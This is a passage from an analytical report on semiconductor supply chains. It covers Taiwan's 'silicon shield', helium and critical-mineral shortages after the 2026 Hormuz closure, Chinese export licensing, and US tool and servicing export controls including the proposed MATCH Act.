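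AI developers can tolerate that delay. Nvidia's Rubin uses 3 nm, so an Arizona fab two generations behind can still make competitive accelerators. The rule benefits Taiwan by preserving its engineering jobs and its importance to the United States.

### Would chipmaking deter an attack on Taiwan?

TSMC makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*, and it makes most of them in Taiwan, within range of Chinese missiles. Proponents of the "silicon shield" argument say this concentration protects Taiwan, because China would lose chips it needs if war stopped the fabs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend them.

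Pham and Scholten (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *The Chain of Peace*, think this explanation overstates the importance of the foundry. If TSMC could run on Taiwanese inputs alone, China could gain years of progress by capturing its fabs. Japan seized South-East Asia's oil fields in the Second World War because whoever held the territory could use the oil. A captured fab, by contrast, would soon stop working without ASML's machines and service, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the lithography machines remotely. Pham and Scholten call this supply network the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

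The network argument is better than the original on one point, because it explains why an invader couldn't just take over the business. The comparison with a testudo is too weak, because a gap in a wall of shields exposes everyone, but a single refusal is enough to stop the fab if every supplier is essential. China would have to win over or replace every supplier.

But making the fabs useless to an invader removes only one motive for invasion. China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, and its leaders may value control of the island far more than its chips. Russia accepted large economic losses when it invaded Ukraine. Pham and Scholten answer that Russia could redirect its energy exports and wanted resources it could extract, whereas advanced chips are hard to replace. Their argument suggests that war would do China more economic damage, but it doesn't show that the damage would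 be enough to deter an invasion.

Losing TSMC might also hurt the United States more than China. Pham and Scholten put America's share of high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 15%. Export controls already keep China from buying many of the best accelerators, while American developers depend on TSMC for nearly all of theirs. A Chinese government worried about falling behind in AI might see some advantage in stopping TSMC's fabs. But war would cut off the phone and computer chips that China's export industries need, along with foreign tools and parts for its own fabs.

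A blockade is an even harder case for either theory, because China wouldn't need to capture or operate anything. Pham and Scholten reply that allied governments could also threaten to cut off China's supplies over lesser acts, if they made clear what would trigger the cutoff and what would end it. The deterrent would then depend on political promises, and Pham and Scholten worry that quarrels between Washington and Europe are weakening those promises.

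Pham and Scholten favour spreading chip production among allies and accept TSMC's Arizona fabs. They oppose moving the whole supply chain to America because the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan if it no longer needed it. They also think broad export controls push China to replace its foreign suppliers, which would leave it with less to lose from a future war. Their approach would keep America vulnerable so that its promise to fight remains believable, and few governments would openly choose that. They concede that their case assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. If the danger is greatest in the next few, a technological lead now could matter more than China's continued dependence later.

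### Does it matter who makes the chips?

A sceptic can argue that production policy is either too late or not very important. If AI transforms the economy by 2028, existing fabs will have made the chips. If it spreads gradually over decades, most of the gains will go to whoever uses AI well, wherever the chips were made. Chip owners will sell or rent computing power to the highest bidder, much as oil producers sold fuel to countries that grew richer by using it.

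A fab that a government subsidises today could affect supply from about 2029 or 2030, early enough to matter if the most important years for AI come in the early 2030s. Computing power is also harder to buy and move than oil. Governments can restrict chip exports, and Chinese developers can't rent unlimited foreign capacity. A developer with fewer accelerators has to train smaller models or run fewer copies. Customers also can't easily check a finished chip for a hidden backdoor, which gives governments some reason to care where it came from.

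A sceptic should therefore accept that ownership of computing power matters and that export controls can change who owns it. These points are a much weaker argument for subsidies, because American developers already get most of TSMC's accelerator output, and moving production from Taiwan to Arizona does not give them more chips or leave China with fewer.

Moving TSMC capacity to America is mainly insurance against losing Taiwan. If the chance of a long interruption were 2% a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 18%. America would then be far better off with 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity, and matching packaging capacity, than with almost none. That could justify a large premium, though the fabs would offer no protection until they opened.

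Subsidies could also increase the global chip supply by persuading TSMC to build fabs it otherwise wouldn't. Clean rooms are in short supply today, so another fab would help wherever it was built. But if EUV machines become the limit on chip production in 2028 or 2029, as Patel expects, a subsidised fab in Arizona will mostly use machines that would otherwise have gone to Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

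## Critical materials: small inputs that can stop a fab

A fab in Arizona would stop without helium, just as one in Taiwan would. Surya Iyer, president of the Minnesota chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, estimates in CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* that 40–50% of the machines in his factory use helium, in hundreds of production steps. He says everything would shut down without it.

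Helium is nevertheless a tiny part of what chips cost. Goodin's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026) puts world production in 2025 at 190 million cubic metres and the base price at about $12 per cubic metre. Chipmakers use about a quarter of all helium, according to a Moody's analyst interviewed in Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. At the base price, that would cost the whole industry about $570 million a year, while foundries alone took in about $53 billion in the second quarter of 2026. But a fab can't replace missing helium by using more of something else, so an input's price is a poor guide to the damage that losing it would do.

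The low price also protects fabs. If helium tripled in price, chipmakers would pay about $1.1 billion more a year, or roughly half a percent of what foundries earn, and they can outbid almost any other buyer. A fab is therefore in danger only when it can't get a material at any price or can't trust what it gets. In early 2019, a faulty batch of photoresist spoiled so many wafers at TSMC that the company lowered its revenue forecast for the quarter by about $550 million. To avoid such mistakes, fabs test a new supplier's product for months before using it in production, a process called qualification.

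### What the materials do

The US Geological Survey (USGS) has the best public figures on several of these materials, including Goodin's on gases, Schnebele's in *Gallium* (2026) and Tolcin's in *Germanium* (2026). For rare earths, The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) gives shares from the International Energy Agency. The last two columns below are much rougher than the others because companies rarely publish their stocks and qualification times vary with the process. The entries for quartz and photoresist are common industry estimates.

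| Material | Use | Main suppliers | Stocks | Time to qualify a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Radio and power chips, lasers, LEDs | China, 99% of primary output (Schnebele) | About 9 weeks at US users | Months |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, infrared lenses, some transistor layers | China leads; also Belgium, Canada, Germany, Russia, US (Tolcin) | – | Months |
| Rare earths | Magnets in machine tools, polishing powders, chamber coatings | China, 91% of refined magnet rare earths (The National) | – | Months; longer for custom magnets |
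| Helium | Cooling wafers, finding leaks, carrying other gases | US 81, Qatar 63 of 190 million m³ (Goodin) | 4–6 months at Samsung and SK hynix in March 2026 | Months |
| Neon | Main gas in DUV lasers | US 110 of 800 million litres; China, Russia and Ukraine also matter (Goodin for the quantities) | – | Months |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | Two companies at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of it | – | Months to a year |
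| Photoresist | Recording the circuit pattern on the wafer | Japanese companies, about 90% | A few months, because it spoils | Six months to over a year |

Making accelerators requires helium, neon, quartz and photoresist. EUV lithography doesn't use neon, but chipmakers still need it for DUV lithography, which a 3 nm wafer goes through about 50 times. Rare earths matter mainly because chipmaking machines contain them. Lithography machines move their wafer stages with powerful rare-earth magnets, and toolmakers coat the insides of etching chambers with yttrium compounds to protect them from plasma.

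Gallium matters much less to accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) lists its main uses as power electronics and radio chips. An AI data centre may have gallium in its power supplies and optical-link lasers, but the processors are silicon. Fabs grow thin silicon-germanium layers in advanced transistors, though most of the germanium America uses goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses. Antimony is used mostly in flame retardants and ammunition. A lasting cut in the supply of these three metals would probably hurt weapons and telecoms makers before it reduced the supply of accelerators.

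### China's licences and the suspended ban

China introduced its mineral controls in stages, mostly during disputes over American chip controls and tariffs. The table shows their status as of 4 December 2026.

| Introduced | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences to export gallium and germanium to any country | In force |
| September 2024 | Licences to export antimony to any country | In force |
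| December 2024 | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military users and uses |
| April 2025 | Licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

A Chinese exporter must apply to the Ministry of Commerce for a licence and state who will use the material and for what. The ministry normally has 45 working days (nine weeks) to decide, which is about as long as American gallium users' stocks would last. The licensing requirement also makes it harder to build a larger stock. According to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), each export needed a committed end use, which made it difficult for buyers outside China to replenish their stocks. The price of gallium in China rose from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420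 in October 2024, before the ban on sales to America.

In November 2024, the USGS estimated that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium could cut American GDP by $3.4 billion. Within weeks, China banned sales of both to the United States. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages and that some companies brought in shipments through third countries.

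For gallium, these routes more than made up for the ban. American imports rose from 11,000 kg in 2024 to an estimated 25,000 kg in 2025. The average price rose about 30%, to $580 per kilogram. Consumption and the stocks that users reported hardly changed, so much of the extra metal may have gone to traders or other holders whose stocks the survey doesn't capture.

China's germanium exports to all countries fell from 36,656 kg in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 kg in the same months of 2025. The average price of the metal doubled between 2024 and 2025. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds, while imports of germanium dioxide, much of it from Canada and Belgium, rose by about half. Combined imports fell by a quarter, from 32,000 to 24,000 kg. Third countries can pass on Chinese material only if China still exports enough to them.

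Customs records can also make a buyer look less dependent on China than it is. Canada, Japan and Germany supplied two-thirds of America's gallium metal in 2021–24, but Canada and Germany produced no primary gallium in those years. Their exports must have come from scrap or from metal produced elsewhere, probably China in many cases. USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) notes that the rare-earth compounds and metals America buys from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia were made from raw materials produced in Australia, China and elsewhere.

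Jackson (2025), in *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*, reports that shortages forced carmakers to pause production at some plants within weeks of China's April 2025 rare-earth licensing controls. The controls applied to every destination, so carmakers couldn't avoid them by buying the same Chinese magnets in another country. Magnets are also finished parts shaped for a particular motor, so a carmaker can't use those made for another customer.

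The October 2025 rules would have gone further by requiring a Chinese licence for some foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and case-by-case approval for uses in making chips at 14 nm and below. The rules were close to an American-style foreign direct product rule and could have reached toolmakers such as ASML. China suspended them before their main provisions took effect, so nobody knows how strictly it would have enforced them.

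China suspended its ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States for a year in November 2025, after presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 24 November 2026, it extended the suspension by only two months, from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the new end date roughly matches that of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, and that the general licensing rules remain in place.

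Trump and Xi are next due to meet on 14–15 December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. As of 4 December, the January dates still stood. The two sides could extend them in Miami, but they have new disputes. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to AI chips in overseas data centres just before the leaders met in November, and that China threatened countermeasures.

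Repeated short suspensions suit a government that wants to bargain. But they also give American buyers time to stock up, as far as the licences allow, and give investors a reason to fund mines and refineries elsewhere. Schnebele counts about 120,000 kg a year of primary gallium capacity outside China, more than six times American consumption, but producers used only about 9,000 kg of that capacity in 2025. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production between 2013 and 2016. Bauxite and zinc ores contain plenty of gallium, so the obstacle is mainly the cost of competing with China. In November 2025, Tom's Hardware expected none of the Western projects to reach significant scale within a year.

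### Helium after the closure of Hormuz

Qatar produces helium as a by-product of natural gas at Ras Laffan and ships almost all of it through the Strait of Hormuz. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, Iranian attacks halted production there and ships could no longer use the strait safely. The world lost about a third of its helium supply within days. Missile strikes on 18 March caused damage that Qatar said would cut its yearly helium exports by 14% and take up to five years to repair, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*.

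The chip industry looked badly exposed. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the customs category that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Qatar supplied 64.7% of South Korea's helium. In late March, Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* said chip fabs were weeks away from being affected. The Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* (2026) warned of meaningful constraints on chipmaking if the disruption lasted through the summer.

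The disruption lasted, but those constraints don't seem to have appeared. In June, TSMC said it expected no significant impact, while the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics said they were operating normally. Polar's fab in Minnesota kept running even though one of its three helium suppliers had begun rationing. The chemist Sophia Hayes said in November that she hadn't heard of any company shutting down a plant (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

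Some of this evidence comes from companies that want to reassure investors, so small or temporary losses could have gone unreported. Reuters reported in March that some firms in the chip supply chain were beginning to see effects on production. But a long stoppage at TSMC or SK hynix would be very hard to hide in a year when their customers badly need chips.

Other users had a harder time. A chemistry laboratory at the University of Chicago told CBS News that its supplier would deliver only half of what it had used the year before, and it had to consider which magnets to sacrifice. Airgas, an American gas company, offered one customer at most half its usual amount and added a surcharge of $13.50 per hundred cubic feet, about 40% of the 2025 base price. By October, spot prices had tripled. Cailianshe, a Chinese financial news service, reported that Qatar had resumed some production in the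 second half of the year, but shipping through the strait was still far below its pre-war level.

The war affected other materials too. In March, bromine, which chipmakers use in etching, reached more than $12,000 a tonne, about twice its usual price, according to The Korea Herald's *Iran tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks*. South Korea gets almost all its bromine from Israel, so the risk to its supply came mainly from the fighting rather than the strait. Evertiq's *South Korea flags risk to semiconductor materials amid Iran conflict* (2026) lists bromine as one of 14 chip-related items, besides helium, for which the country depended heavily on the Middle East, though it could get many of them at home or from other markets. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up CO₂ buying as supplies tighten* that South Korean stocks of high-purity carbon dioxide had fallen below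 normal by June. The war may have contributed, because carbon dioxide is often a by-product of refineries and petrochemical plants.

### How long a stock lasts

A fab that loses one supplier draws on its stock only to cover the missing part of its normal use:

weeks until the stock runs out = weeks of stock ÷ (1 − share of normal use still covered)

The fab is safe if its stock lasts longer than it takes to qualify a replacement. South Korea's helium supply in March 2026 is an example. Deccan Herald's *Helium Crisis Fear?* cites a source at a helium supplier who said Samsung and SK hynix held four to six months of stock, or about 17–26 weeks. The Korea Herald quotes an industry official who said recycling could cover about 20% of demand. The last row below assumes that chipmakers could also buy 20% of their normal needs by outbidding other users.

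| What the chipmaker still has | Share of use covered | 17-week stock lasts | 26-week stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliveries, no recycling | 0% | 17 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Deliveries from outside Qatar | 35% | 26 weeks | 40 weeks |
| The same, with recycling | 55% | 38 weeks | 58 weeks |
| The same, with recycling and extra purchases | 75% | 69 weeks | 105 weeks |

If a new supplier took 26 weeks to qualify, a company with a 17-week stock of helium and no other source would be nine weeks short. With its usual deliveries from outside Qatar, it would have just enough. Recycling and extra purchases would give it months to spare. The table may overstate the gain from recycling, because some fabs probably recycled helium before the war. It may also overstate how long stocks would last, if the supplier's estimate already allowed for continuing deliveries.

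In practice, South Korea didn't need 26 weeks. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that the United States had become the leading source of helium and other noble gases for all three by mid-July, less than 20 weeks after the war began. Rich Brooke, a former executive at the gas company Air Liquide, told CBS News that Asian chipmakers traditionally had two qualified sources, Qatar and the American company Exxon. Many fabs could therefore switch to helium they had already tested. When China temporarily banned helium exports in July, South Korea's government told Edaily that the country's chipmakers would be unaffected because they bought very little from China.

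The same calculation shows how much gallium must have gotten past the ban. American users held 3,400 kg at the end of 2025 and used 19,000 kg that year, so their stock would last about nine weeks with no new supply. To keep going for 26 weeks, they would need to get 64% of the gallium they use from other sources. The ban lasted about 11 months, yet they ended 2025 with almost the same reported stock as a year earlier.

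#### Rationing by price

Algerie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium* (2026) puts the world's prewar helium production capacity at 206.7 million cubic metres a year and demand at about 175.6 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, capacity would fall to 143.7 million, about 18% less than demand. If chipmakers accounted for a quarter of demand and bought everything they wanted, all other users together would have to cut their consumption by 24%.

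That assumes producers could use all their spare capacity and buyers would accept gas from any of them. Some of that capacity is in Russia, and the United States and the European Union ban imports of Russian helium. If world output fell by a third and nobody drew on reserves, users other than chipmakers would have to cut their consumption by 44%. The cut would be painful for laboratories, hospitals and welders, but either way there would be enough helium for chips.

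### Stockpiles, second sources, recycling and substitution

A stockpile works immediately, but some materials keep much better than others. Gallium is easy to store, and a full year of American consumption would cost only about $11 million at the 2025 import price. However, a sudden large purchase would raise the price, and China might block it by refusing export licences. Photoresist spoils within months. Liquid helium stays liquid in its shipping containers for only 35–40 days, so a chipmaker can't build up a large reserve by storing containers at the fab.

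Gas companies store helium in underground salt caverns instead. Linde opened one in Texas in 2025 that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 83 million cubic metres), which is more than Qatar produced that year. The Moody's analyst thinks the existing caverns hold more than chipmakers use in a year. The United States sold its Federal Helium Reserve in 2024, less than two years before the war.

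A second source is more durable, provided the fab qualifies it before the crisis and the two suppliers don't depend on the same mine, refinery or shipping route. Even then, switching suppliers can make fabs depend heavily on another single site. American helium exports have risen by 70% since the war began, and if they stayed that high for a year, they would exceed the 2025 total by about 27 million cubic metres, or 42% of Qatar's output. But most American helium comes from one facility in Wyoming, so an accident there would now do far more damage to Asian fabs than it would have done in 2025.

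Recycling reduces how much a fab has to buy, but it can't restart a fab that has lost its supply, because every cycle loses some material. Substitution takes longest. Goodin notes that other rare gases can replace helium where a process needs only an inert atmosphere, so a fab could save some of its helium for cooling. A fab that changes a gas in a sensitive step has to test the whole process again, so it would usually rather pay more for the gas it already uses.

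### Why so few fabs have stopped

Earlier supply shocks fit the same pattern as helium. Two Ukrainian companies made about half of the world's chip-grade neon until Russia's invasion in 2022 forced them to stop. The Deep Dive's *Qatar Shutdown Threatens A Third Of Global Helium Supply* says other producers replaced the lost neon within months. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of EUV photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers got some photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and Japan approved some of the exports. Hurricane Helene closed the quartz mines at Spruce Pine in September 2024, but the larger operator restarted about two weeks later. None of these events is known to have stopped a major fab for long.

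Forecasters often assumed that a fab would lose its supplier's whole share of the market and run down its stock at the normal rate. They gave too little weight to spare capacity, deliveries from other suppliers and especially the price chipmakers can pay. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) correctly predicted in April that the 2026 shock posed no immediate threat to chip production. In March, Fortune quoted an expert who thought the first weeks would probably be the worst, while suppliers rerouted their containers. *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) reported that about 200 of those containers were stranded at the strait. Fabs got through that period by drawing on their stocks.

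This protection failed for carmakers in 2025. A magnet is also a tiny part of the price of a car, and carmakers would gladly have paid more, but officials in Beijing decided who got the magnets, so a higher bid didn't help. Helium buyers, by contrast, could still bid for two-thirds of the world's supply. A state that controls almost all of a material and requires export licenses for every destination could probably harm chipmakers more than the war in the Gulf has so far, at least until their suppliers found or built another source.

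A long shortage could also weaken defences that have worked for nine months. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports Qatar's estimate that fully restoring Ras Laffan will take at least three years from the strikes. Meanwhile, gas companies are drawing on the helium in their caverns, and Brooke says how long America can keep supplying Asia depends partly on how much the companies can still recover.

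## Export controls on chipmaking tools and their servicing

Export controls on chipmaking tools leave fabs free to keep running the machines they already have. They therefore work far more slowly than China's rare-earth licences, which stopped some car plants within weeks. The United States and its allies have tightened the tool controls several times since 2019, and Chinese chipmakers have repeatedly bought large numbers of the machines they could still legally buy. American lawmakers now want to close the remaining gaps and restrict the repair of machines already in China.

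### From one blocked sale to a system of rules

The controls began in 2019, when the Dutch government blocked an EUV sale by letting ASML's export licence lapse. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says Chinese manufacturers then turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy freely.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, introduced broad restrictions on tools for making logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and dense DRAM. BIS also barred American citizens, residents and companies from supporting such production in China without a licence, so American toolmakers pulled engineers out of several Chinese fabs.

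These rules didn't cover most of the tools that ASML and Tokyo Electron sold from their home countries. After months of American diplomacy, Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of tools in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines that September. From the start of 2024, ASML could no longer ship those machines to China.

In December 2024, BIS restricted about 140 more organisations and extended its controls to many tools made in countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel. It exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the United States has made no substantive update to its tool controls since then. BIS did issue a rule on the affiliates of restricted companies in September 2025, but suspended it that November as part of the trade truce with China.

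### How the controls apply to one machine

ASML's NXT:1980i is an immersion DUV machine that can print chips for cars or, with multipatterning, 7 nm chips for AI. The main legal instruments treat it differently.

A licence requirement means the seller must ask a government for permission before shipping. The government may decide case by case or start from a presumption that it will refuse, so the requirement alone is a poor guide to how many machines will be shipped. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025 by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110, refused 22 and returned 32 without a decision, and the other 32 were still pending. The approved items were probably for older processes, because BIS presumed denial only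 for tools "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below.

An American company needs a licence to sell almost anything to a firm on the BIS Entity List, but it can often sell the same tool to an unlisted firm without one. A countrywide control applies to every buyer in China, listed or not.

The foreign direct product rule could give the United States jurisdiction over sales of ASML's NXT:1980i, which is built in the Netherlands but contains chips and other parts that depend on American technology. The United States mostly doesn't use the rule this way because the Netherlands is exempt. A related rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts, and BIS can set that share at zero. It did so in late 2023 for sales of the NXT:1980i to advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government took over licensing of the model in September 2024.

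The next table shows what Chinese-owned fabs could buy as of early December 2026.

| ASML machine | Fab making advanced chips | Fab making only older chips |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | No | No |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i (immersion DUV) | No | No |
| NXT:1980i (immersion DUV) | Only with a licence, which is unlikely | Usually yes |

The bottom right cell shows the largest gap. A government that approves a sale to a fab making car chips has to trust the buyer not to move the machine or start making better chips with it. According to the Select Committee, Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero.

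### How many machines China has

China imported about 180 DUV machines in 2021–24. That figure must refer to immersion machines, since ASML sold China more than that number of lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 alone. The Select Committee's shares of ASML's unit sales support it:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines ASML sold worldwide | 81 | 125 | 129 |
| China's share | 26% | 45% | 70% |
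| Implied number sold to China | 21 | 56 | 90 |

These add up to 167 machines in three years, which leaves about 13 for 2021, a plausible number. More than half of them arrived in 2024, after the Dutch had restricted exports of the more advanced models.

IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers kept buying DUV machines, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, and that they probably have over 300 running. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* estimates at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

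IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If so, a ban on new sales would not limit their lithography until about the end of 2029. Years of public debate about a ban gave them time to prepare.

### What the Select Committee found

The Select Committee spent 11 months investigating five toolmakers that together have an estimated 80–85% of the market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and ASML. All five supplied sales data for their 2022–24 financial years and part of 2025. The committee assumed the data were accurate and did not look for or allege any breach of the law.

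It then checked the toolmakers' Chinese customers against three American government lists: the Entity List, a list of companies in which Americans may not invest, and a list of companies linked to the Chinese military. It also counted known affiliates of listed companies as restricted. For each year, it separately totaled sales to companies already restricted at the time and sales to all companies restricted by February 2025. The difference between the two totals shows how much equipment companies bought before the United States restricted them.

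Companies already under US restrictions accounted for 29% of Lam's Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7% in 2024. But the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 39% to 59%. The share from customers that were not yet restricted, but would be by February 2025, therefore rose from about 10% to 52%, or from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion.

Several of these later additions had close ties to companies already listed. SwaySure and PST, two chipmakers that BIS listed in December 2024, belong to the same Shenzhen state investor as PXW, a Huawei-linked fab listed two years earlier. The investor also owns SiCarrier, which is trying to replace foreign toolmakers. The memory chipmaker CXMT is restricted, but CXJD, which has the same ultimate owner, is not. All five toolmakers sold to CXJD.

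The committee concludes that Lam "may have" moved sales from restricted companies to substitutes. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because new Chinese fabs were buying tools anyway. The comparison also involves some hindsight, because BIS tends to restrict companies that are building advanced fabs, and such companies buy a lot of equipment in the year before they are restricted. The sales data also can't show whether any tool later moved from one fab to another.

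The suspended affiliates rule would have closed part of this gap by automatically restricting any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. It would still have missed some cases, because companies can cooperate without owning each other, and in China the same local government can direct several of them.

The second main finding is that two toolmakers in allied countries, Tokyo Electron and ASML, sold $1.23 billion and $2.98 billion of equipment and services in 2024 to companies already under restriction. The three American toolmakers' combined sales to such companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Tokyo Electron's and ASML's sales were generally legal, since Japan and the Netherlands hadn't adopted the whole American list.

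China spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and provided 39% of their revenue. The committee nevertheless says the controls have had some success, because China's capacity for advanced logic chips grew only slowly. It recommends countrywide controls on many more tools, including all that process standard 300 mm wafers.

### Servicing as a second control

A government can't recall a machine after delivery, but it can restrict the help that keeps the machine working. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time engineers at their customers' fabs to clean, calibrate and repair their tools. For example, a DUV machine's laser wears out, and an engineer has to replace it with one from an approved supplier such as ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. The toolmaker also updates the machine's software and helps the fab adjust its process when yields fall.

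Lam, Applied Materials and KLA can't service tools at advanced Chinese fabs without a US licence. According to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan still allow ASML and Tokyo Electron to do so, even for models they can no longer sell there. ASML also has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024, ASML asked BIS for licences to send items to its own Chinese repair companies and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that BIS restricted in December 2024. BIS had approved none of the applications that the Select Committee saw, but ASML could still supply most items from the Netherlands.

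A ban on new chipmaking machines constrains a rival only once it needs more capacity than its installed machines provide. A servicing ban could bring that date forward by reducing the number of installed machines that keep working. A chipmaker with three years of stockpiled machines would also find them harder to install, because the bills now before Congress count installation as servicing.

#### How fast would output fall?

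IO+ says yields at Chinese fabs would degrade within 12–18 months without ASML's maintenance, but gives no source, measurement or named expert. ChinaTalk mentions a stronger claim, that all the tools would be inoperable within a year, but attributes it only to "some experts" and doubts it.

A simple calculation shows what they would require. It assumes that a fixed share of machines, invented for this example, breaks down each month in a way that local engineers can't repair. The last column below also assumes that the fab strips one of every four broken machines for parts to fix the other three.

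| Machines lost each month | Still running after 12 months | After 18 months | After 18 months, with stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 83% | 96% |
| 3% | 69% | 58% | 87% |
| 5% | 54% | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 63% |
| 22% | 5% | 1% | 36% |

Nearly every machine would stop within a year only if more than a fifth of those still running failed permanently each month. That seems unlikely, because the local engineers who repaired the machines before the controls could keep repairing them. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their Chinese field engineers in China, often through subcontractors, and ChinaTalk expects those engineers to stay and do the same work for higher pay.

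Parts would be harder to replace than people. Beijing RSLaser makes light sources that might substitute for Cymer's, and a grey market already sells unauthorised parts for many tools, but China has no equivalent of Zeiss's optics. A fab can strip some machines to repair others only if the machines fail in different ways. If the same lens assembly wears out in all of them, the fab will have no working spare.

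Yield could fall long before a machine stops working. A scanner that drifts slightly out of alignment can still print car chips but may ruin 7 nm chips, which depend on multipatterning. AI chip production would therefore probably be affected first. A fab could protect it for a while by using its best-maintained machines for 7 nm chips and the worse ones for older products.

The withdrawal of American engineers in October 2022 offers some evidence of how Chinese fabs cope without foreign servicing. Losing American service did not stop the advanced fabs within 18 months, and four years later SMIC is still producing and makes AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. But BIS licensed some continued supplies, and the fabs kept their Dutch and Japanese engineers. China is also stronger in making etching and deposition tools than lithography machines. Losing ASML's support would be harder to withstand,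 and nobody outside the fabs can predict the effect with much confidence.

### The MATCH Act, from the bill texts

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would write tool controls into American law and make allies adopt them. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. Its three public versions, which differ in important ways, are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), and a replacement text for the House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

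| Provision | Original House bill | Senate bill | House replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | All, whatever their performance | All | Those in listed export categories |
| Chipmakers covered by name or reference | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence needed, policy of refusal | Licence needed, policy of refusal | Licence needed |
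| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years |

#### What it would ban

The DUV ban would apply to all of China, which would end the distinction that kept the NXT:1980i on sale. All three versions exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. The bills also cover other tools that China can't make in quantity at a comparable standard. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool counts as comparable only if a chipmaker outside China would be just as willing to use it as the market leader's.

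The named firms would face wider restrictions that stop them from buying almost any tool or part under American jurisdiction. The two original bills extend these restrictions to the covered companies' subsidiaries, joint ventures and research partners, which would include many of the unlisted affiliates that the Select Committee described. The House replacement has no such clause. It still covers all Chinese toolmakers and any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, but officials would again have to determine which fabs make them.

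Every version of the legislation defines servicing broadly, to include installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. Under the original bills, servicing would require a licence that officials would be directed to refuse, while the replacement only requires a licence. The change may be smaller than it looks, because under another clause of the replacement, officials are asked to certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard" as exports, which face a presumption of denial.

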